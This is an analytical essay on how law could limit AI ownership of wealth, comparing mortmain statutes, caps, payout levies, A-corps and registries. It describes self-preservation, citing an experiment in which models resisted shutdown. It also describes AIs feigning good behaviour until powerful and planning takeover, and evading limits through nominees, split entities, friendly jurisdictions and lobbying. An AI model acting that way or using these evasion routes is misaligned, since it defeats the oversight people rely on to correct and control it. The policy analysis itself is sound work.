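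Markovic reports two open questions: how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the human in charge, and how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. Both gaps are serious. In the Middle Ages, English monasteries used trusted friends to hold land for them, and a hired nominee could do a similar job for an AI.

Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, people who develop, modify or use an AI cannot defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. But the law helps only if the victim can find one of those people.

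### What defenders of AI rights could answer

Public opinion in the United States favours the critics. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Governments are less united. In the same month, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of "non-human corporations".

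One possible answer to Hoel and Aguirre is that the state can always abolish what it has created. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI with fundamental rights could lawfully be subject to a switch that suspended it and saved its data so that it could be restarted later. They see no conflict of rights for AI-run companies because, they note, governments can dissolve corporations at their discretion.

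This works well against one company in the state that chartered it, but less well against thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands, because an American regulator cannot dissolve them. Dissolving a company also does not delete the AI that ran it, so the AI could soon be running another.

Defenders could also say that fines are enough for an AI that needs money to pursue its goals. But if an AI-run company gains $1 million from an offence and expects regulators to catch it one time in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million to deter it. A company with only $2 million could not pay that, and an AI could keep its wealth in one company while another took the risks. So the penalties that Salib and Goldstein propose would work only if courts could reach everything the AI owned. Brakel doubts that taking an AI's money is comparable to fining a person. Salib and Goldstein would reply that only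 the AI's behaviour matters, but nobody has tested how an AI with its own property would respond to penalties.

A more promising defence is that a special legal status could be narrower than the one companies already have. Salib and Goldstein's version would give an AI no right to copy itself and forbid it to buy political influence, whereas an AI that ran an ordinary American company could spend the company's money on elections. Lawmakers taking this approach would also have to stop AIs from operating through companies, or an AI could choose a company for its broader rights.

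Hoel and Aguirre would expect the narrow version to grow, and the history of corporations partly supports them. Early American charters tightly restricted companies, but most of those limits later disappeared, and companies gained constitutional protection. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compare robot rights to corporate rights, which they say have mainly helped capital gain political influence at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Corporate rights still have limits, however. Some Delaware towns let companies that own property vote in municipal elections, but companies cannot vote in state or federal ones.

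Some supporters of AI rights want much more than property rights. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs under complete human control would have reason to escape or to campaign for legal freedom. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that forcing AIs to serve human values while denying them rights will teach them to pretend to share those values and to secretly plan a takeover. It calls for AIs to have the right to modify themselves and to be protected from any interference they have not agreed to. An AI with those rights could refuse the oversight that Salib and Goldstein's safeguards depend on.

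## Whether the old limits would bind an AI owner

The duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to AI property rights restrict what an AI may do, but not how much it may own. Lawmakers who wanted to limit its wealth would probably start with the tools their predecessors used on abbeys, corporations and trusts. No AI yet owns property, so no legislature has applied those tools to one. The calculations below, and any conclusions not credited to a named author, are inferences from how each rule treats existing owners.

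### An owner that grows by half each year

Suppose an AI owns 0.001% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 50% a year after costs while total wealth grows by 5%. The 50% rate is extreme, and competition would eventually lower it. It is the rate at which copies multiplied in the earlier example of an AI that spends all its earnings on hardware.

The AI's share of total wealth grows by a factor of 1.50/1.05, or about 1.43, each year. The share doubles roughly every two years, reaching 1% after about 19 years and 10% after about 26.

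The assumptions become less plausible as the AI's share of all wealth approaches 10%. At that share, 50% growth in the AI's wealth would account for all of the 5% growth in total wealth, so everyone else's wealth would not grow. If everyone else's wealth grew by 5% instead, the AI would still reach 10% in about 26 years.

### Licences to acquire property

A law modelled on the mortmain statutes would require an AI to get permission before acquiring certain kinds of property. It would work best for property that is hard to hide or move, such as land, power stations and data centres, but it could also cover advanced chips. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that an AI needs computing power to run, and that more of it lets the AI run more copies with more memory. A government that controlled access to chips would therefore have some power over an AI, whatever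 its goals.

An AI could rent its computing power from a cloud company, so the law would have to cover renting as well as buying, as the 1279 statute did.

Licences can also turn into a tax. By the sixteenth century an English licence cost about 15% of the land's price. If the AI in the example paid an extra 15% on everything it bought, its growth would fall from 50% to about 43% a year, and it would reach 10% of world wealth in 29 or 30 years instead of 26. The fee alone would only delay the AI, though officials could stop it by sometimes refusing permission.

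### Perpetuity and accumulation periods

The rules against perpetuities and accumulations would hardly affect an AI that owned property outright, for the same reasons that they do not affect a company. If a programmer leaves $1 million to such an AI, the AI's interest in the money vests when the programmer dies, even if the AI still has the money a thousand years later. The rule against accumulations restricts a donor's instructions to save income, and an AI that reinvests its own income is not following such instructions.

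Both rules could apply if the programmer put the money in trust for the AI, or if the AI set up a long trust itself. But an owner that never dies has little need for a trust to control its property in the distant future.

A donor might also try to use an AI as a "life in being", one of the lives that measure the perpetuities period, and so tie up property until 21 years after that AI ceased to exist. Existing law is firmly against this. In 1932 an Irish judge, dealing with money left for the upkeep of a man's greyhounds, held that the lives had to be human.

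Like a company, an AI might never end, since someone could restore it from a saved copy years after shutting it down. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, so a retired model might never count as dead. If courts accepted an AI as a life in being, the period could last forever and the rule would have no effect. The question does not arise in England, which fixes the period at 125 years, or in American states that have no period.

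To restrict an AI that owned property outright, a legislature would have to limit ownership itself. It could make the AI sell each asset after a set number of years, much as Parliament in 1891 made charities sell land that people had left to them. That would put the assets back on the market, but the AI would keep the proceeds.

### Limits on purpose, term and size

A stated purpose can keep an AI out of particular activities, such as making weapons, without doing much to limit its growth. Arbel and colleagues argue that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. An AI that manages a warehouse, for example, may have reason to acquire more stock and better software, and it could grow very large without leaving the warehouse business.

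Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a modern version of the purpose limit. An AI would run an operating company in Cyprus or Malta. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. The operating company's articles would ban human rights violations and work on weapons. A breach would immediately suspend the AI's autonomy, and the holding company would take over. This is much quicker than a nineteenth-century suit to revoke a charter, but it depends on the person who controls the holding company noticing the breach and wanting to act. A pilot company is under development.

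A limit on the company's lifespan would bind a fast-growing AI surprisingly early. In the example, a 20-year term would end when the AI owned about 1.25% of world wealth. But the limit would achieve nothing if the assets then went to another company controlled by the same AI.

A cap on everything an AI owns is the only old limit that would work the same way at any growth rate. Once the AI reached the cap, it would have to give up any further gains, as the Bank of the United States would have had to do at $15 million. A cap on share capital alone would let the AI retain profits without limit, as Ford did. The cap should also be a percentage of total wealth, because a sum of money would soon be out of date.

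Arbel and colleagues mention a more flexible version, in which voters could tie the size of an AI-run company to its record of trustworthiness. But an AI planning to misbehave once it was powerful would have a strong reason to behave well until then, so a good record would be weak evidence about the AIs the limit was meant to stop.

### Payout rules and periodic taxes

American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, and many British trusts pay up to 6% of their value every ten years. The table applies both charges to the AI in the example, at several assumed growth rates for its assets. In every row, the AI starts with 0.001% of world wealth, total wealth grows by 5% a year, and each charge falls on the AI's assets at the end of the year. The last column shows the annual levy that would stop the AI's share of world wealth from rising.

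| Assumed growth of the AI's wealth | Years to reach 10%, no charge | Years with a 5% payout each year | Years with a 6% charge every ten years | Levy that holds its share steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 198 | Never, as its share falls | 227 | 4.5% a year |
| 20% | 69 | 112 | 72 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 43 | 57 | 44 | 19% |
| 50% | 26 | 30 | 26 | 30% |
| 100% | 14 | 16 | 14 | 47.5% |

The levy comes from this formula:

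levy = (r − g) / (1 + r)

Here r is the owner's growth rate before the levy and g is the growth rate of total wealth. For an AI growing at 50%, the levy is 0.45/1.50, or 30% of its assets every year, which would take 90% of its annual gain. For an ordinary fund that earned 7% while total wealth grew by 4%, the levy would be only 0.03/1.07, or 2.8%.

The 5% payout rule is therefore more than enough to hold back an ordinary fund and even an AI whose wealth grows by 10% a year, but it would delay an AI growing by 50% a year by only about four years. The ten-year charge is too small to matter much at any of these rates. It is also less effective against fast growth because it comes so rarely. At 50% a year, an AI would become nearly 58 times as rich between charges.

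A payout rule also has to say who may receive the money. A foundation's grants must serve charitable purposes. If an AI could count payments to its own copies, or to companies it controlled, it would still control the money. Brensing's plan raises another problem, because it would make the operating company spend half its net profits on research, legal work and political advocacy, partly to win recognition for artificial entities. If an AI earned 50% a year and retained half, it would need about 53 years to reach 10% of world wealth, much longer than under the 5% rule, but some of the money it spent would go towards changing the law in its favour.

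Economists have begun to consider how to tax such owners. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) warn that advanced AI may erode taxes on both wages and human consumption. They suggest that if autonomous AI systems come to produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources, taxing them could be treated as a harvesting problem, in which the right tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future.

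Taxing AIs heavily now would leave them less wealth to grow and be taxed later, just as a larger catch today leaves fewer fish to breed. A patient society might therefore tax AIs lightly for decades to collect more later. But the AIs' share of wealth would rise in the meantime, and they might become strong enough to resist higher taxes. A tax meant to limit their control would have to start earlier than one meant to raise the most money.

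### Owners that can split

An AI could avoid a cap on each owner's wealth by dividing its property among several companies. If the law limited each owner to $10 million, an AI with $1 billion could use a hundred companies. At the $1,000 annual tax in Delaware's draft bill, keeping them all registered would cost $100,000 a year, or 0.01% of its wealth. A levy with a tax-free threshold has the same flaw, because each new company would get its own threshold. A flat percentage levy with no threshold avoids this problem, because it takes the same total from a hundred owners with $10 million each as from one owner with $1 billion.

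Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank applies similar reasoning to liability in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, their owners can spread a business over many entities with very little capital each. Minimum capital rules for each entity then become ineffective, and even very small entities preserve most of the protection from liability.

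Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having accidents in the same year, and a shared defect removes that protection. Zucca proposes combining the liability of entities under common control, making a model's developer liable for harm from its defects, and requiring the developer to hold capital to pay for that harm. A cap on wealth would likewise have to apply to the combined wealth of all entities under common control.

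#### A-corps

Before regulators can add up an AI's holdings, they have to decide what counts as one AI. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a household that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate AIs were involved.

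They call for two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identity separates AIs into units with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the AI that misbehaved.

Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is as happy about the other's success as her own, Anna can take the blame for Betty, or transfer all her assets to Betty before a court seizes them. The law must then treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

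Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal person, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A secure digital key would authorise everything it did. The AI with the main key could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.

The scheme relies on the AIs to sort themselves into workable groups. An AI that gave full access to another with different goals might lose all the A-corp's money, so it would share control only with AIs it trusted. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and a fine would then affect the AIs responsible for its conduct.

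This mechanism gives AIs a reason to keep outsiders out of an A-corp, but much less reason to put everything they control into the same one. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs, capital requirements and inconvenience to discourage AIs from creating many A-corps, and they note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T faces no cap on the size of each subsidiary. A cap would give AIs a new reason to split their assets among several A-corps, and an A-corp that could move its assets to a sister company before a court seized them would be in the same position as the second pair of twins.

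An A-corp also differs from an AI that owns property outright because an A-corp has human owners, who can take its profits and could even withdraw everything and close it. That would be a real check on the AI, although owners of a very profitable A-corp might prefer to leave the money in it to grow.

### One firm or many

Antitrust law would face the same question whenever copies of one model competed with each other. Suppose twenty companies each have 5% of a market and let copies of the same AI set their prices. If the companies count as separate firms, the concentration index is 500, which is very low. If they count as one firm, it is 10,000, the figure for a complete monopoly.

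If one parent owned all twenty companies, they would count as a single firm under *Copperweld* and could set prices together without breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act.

If twenty unrelated people owned the companies, an agreement on prices would be illegal. But identical copies of an AI model with similar information might all choose the same high price without communicating, and section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply without an agreement. No single company would have enough of the market to be a monopolist either. The government might argue that the companies were really one firm because the shared model made their decisions. That argument would defeat any conspiracy claim, because a firm cannot conspire with itself. The government would then have to persuade a court to treat companies with no common owner as a single monopolist.

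Whether copies would act as one depends on their goals. Arbel and colleagues distinguish a copy that wants users to receive help, which has no reason to compete with other copies, from one that wants to provide the help itself, which might. Their paper cites a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models that no other computer held a copy of them. Models that had already resisted being shut down then resisted more often. This suggests that some models care whether a copy survives, but it is weak evidence about how copies would behave in business, especially if each worked for a different owner.

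Even if a court counted all the copies as one firm, it could not use antitrust law to limit wealth in general. In the example, the AI could own a tenth of every market in the world and still be far below the market share from which judges infer monopoly power. If it had grown by reinvesting its earnings, it would have made no acquisitions to challenge.

### Nominees, friendly states and lobbying

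An AI that reached a limit could ask a person to hold property for it, as English abbeys asked trusted friends. It would be easy to find someone. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that several websites already let AI agents hire people to act for them in the physical world.

Holding property through nominees would be risky for an AI. The law would treat the nominee as the owner, so the nominee could keep the property, and an AI that sued to recover it would have to admit that it had evaded the limit. An AI could reduce the risk by using many nominees with small holdings, or by keeping the keys needed to spend the money. A law against nominees would therefore have to apply according to who made the decisions, not just whose name was on the title. It could also reward nominees who reported the arrangement.

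An AI might instead have no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes software that prepares tax returns after all record of its owner has disappeared. If nobody can tax its income, it can charge less than competitors that pay tax, and may eventually replace them. People would then have a reason to create ownerless AIs, and AIs might create more of them without human instruction.

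Fagan would let the first person to take control of an untraceable AI become its owner, who would then owe the tax. If capturing it cost more than it was worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty. The 1279 mortmain statute created a similar incentive by letting the lord who had lost income take the land. But Fagan's approach could encourage theft, because a hacker who broke into somebody's AI could claim to have found it without an owner. It would also be of little use against an AI better at computer security than the people trying to capture it.

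An AI owner could avoid any limit that depended on where it was registered by registering in a friendlier jurisdiction. Brensing chose Cyprus and Malta partly because their law lets one company serve as another's director. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, and that large economies can set those standards by acting first. The American farmland laws suggest that limits based on where property is located would be more dependable, since a company registered in Delaware still has to obey Iowa's rules about land in Iowa. A country could apply its levy to the data centres, power stations and land within its borders, whoever owned them, but the AI's shares and cryptocurrency would be harder to reach.

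An AI owner could lobby to remove a limit instead of evading it. Kolt compares AIs with corporations, which used their legal recognition to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends. AIs may also be able to shape the law more directly, because governments have started using them to write rules. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Kolt warns that an AI in this role could write lenient cryptocurrency rules that made its own transactions easier. A ban on political spending would not cover this, because the AI would be helping to write the law at the government's request.

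### What enforcement would need

A government can enforce any of these limits only if it knows what an AI owns. Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry that would list each A-corp's human owners and the public keys that identify its agents. A bank could check an agent's credentials in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The registry could also show what each agent is allowed to do, so that a payment above the agent's limit would fail.

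They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A person hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Their proposal would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for AIs that act in public and require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm, and banks might have to refuse unregistered agents.

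*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (September 2026) proposes giving each autonomous system an "activity passport" that records its work, then dividing the value of each task among labour, software, robots, data and capital. The companies that benefited would owe the tax, so the AI would not need to be a legal person. This could work while humans or ordinary companies own AI systems, but an AI that kept its own earnings would leave no separate beneficiary to tax.

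Regulators would also need a rule for when to add different entities' holdings together. American law already has several. For example, it combines a foundation's shares with those of its main donors and their families, and it treats a company as controlling a bank if the Federal Reserve finds that the company has a controlling influence. For AIs, regulators could presume that two entities were related if they shared an owner or a main key, or if one regularly transferred assets to the other for less than they were worth. The entities could then try to prove that they were independent.

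A rule that treated every user of the same model as one owner would be too broad, since a bakery and a bank might both use a popular model and have nothing else in common. But a test based only on common control might miss cooperation between AIs with separate owners.

Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, imagines an ageing novelist who wants his AI companion to manage his property and look after his adopted son. Cheong asks what would happen if a thousand such companions inherited money and pooled it to influence markets or politics. Each would have received its money from a different family, so no common owner would link them. Cheong suggests that for now the law should perhaps let a companion do no more than keep running under contract and spend limited sums on somebody's behalf. That would prevent the accumulation from starting, so regulators would not have to detect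 cooperation among companions later.

#### Speed and sanctions

In the example, the AI's share of world wealth would rise from 1% to 10% in about six and a half years. The Google search case has lasted more than six years and is still on appeal. A limit that took effect only after a lawsuit of that length would come too late, so a levy or a cap would have to apply automatically, with disputes settled afterward.

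AI could help regulators keep up. Kolt expects AI agents to be able to detect tax evasion and other offences on a scale that human officials cannot match. But automated enforcement could also punish every minor breach, suppress dissent and give great power to whoever controlled it. And because a few base models may underlie most agents, the AIs that enforced a limit might have the same faults, and perhaps the same interests, as the AIs that owned the property. A government could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having human auditors check a sample of cases.

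Kolt also doubts that penalties would always work. Developers may not want to build AIs that could lose money to a court, and people may be unable to shut down an AI more capable than they are. An AI's motives may be so unlike a person's or a company's that the threat of losing its assets would not deter it. A levy does not need to deter anyone if the government can collect it directly from a bank or a data centre. But no rule of property law would limit an AI that could move or defend its assets.

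### Whether a limit would do more harm than good

Opponents of a cap could say that it would stop an AI when it was most useful. If an AI earns 50% on its assets by developing medicines, and the next owner would earn 5%, moving $100 from the AI to that owner loses $45 of income in the first year alone. An AI at its cap would also gain nothing from further honest trade, so it would lose the incentive for peace that Salib and Goldstein hope trade will provide.

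An AI owner would also have a reason to hide its wealth. Arbel and colleagues argue that capable AIs with bad goals would seek resources even if the law gave them no way to own any, and would do so less visibly. An A-corp at least puts the assets where a court can find them. If many A-corps profited from peaceful trade, they might also help stop any that turned against people.

They answer the fear that A-corps would dominate the economy by arguing that the profits from automation will go to someone, and that without A-corps those profits may go to the few companies that own the technology. They think governments could tax A-corps and share the money with the public, and that voters could still regulate them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *personhood for digital minds is good*, goes further and argues that letting AIs multiply and trade would spread their abilities more widely and make it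 harder for any one group to stay dominant.

These are good reasons to prefer a levy to a fixed cap. Under the 30% levy in the example, the AI would keep a tenth of its gains, so it would continue to profit from honest trade. Its wealth would grow by 5% a year, in line with everyone else's. The levy would also move resources to other owners gradually, and the government could spend the money on whatever people most needed. But the AI would have less to invest in work it did better than anyone else.

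How much the world would lose depends on where the AI's profits came from. An AI that cured diseases would make other people richer too, while one that made its money by outwitting other investors would mostly take their wealth. It would be hard to design a levy that treated the two differently. But once an AI held a tenth of all wealth and was still growing by 50% a year, other people would become poorer unless the whole economy grew much faster than 5% a year.

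Hidden wealth is harder to use, which weakens the argument about concealment. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect an AI outside the system to struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could sue. If hiding slowed the growth of an AI's wealth from 50% to 20% a year, the AI would need 69 years instead of 26 to reach 10% of world wealth, even if nobody ever found it. Concealment would be a much better choice for an AI with plenty of willing nominees or a friendly government, so the levy would depend on action against both.

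Whether many AIs would keep one another in check also depends on whether they have different goals. A thousand companies running copies of one model might compete, or they might act as a single owner, in which case spreading ownership among them would not be a safeguard.

Lawmakers could let an AI own property within limits. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and assign for particular purposes, such as having someone to sanction when a contract goes wrong. An AI could have the right to make contracts and own property, subject to a levy that began only when its combined holdings passed a threshold. If the threshold were 0.1% of world wealth, the AI in the example could trade for about 13 years before it owed anything. By then its share would have grown a hundredfold, and the levy would have to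 be ready, because without it the share would double again in two years.
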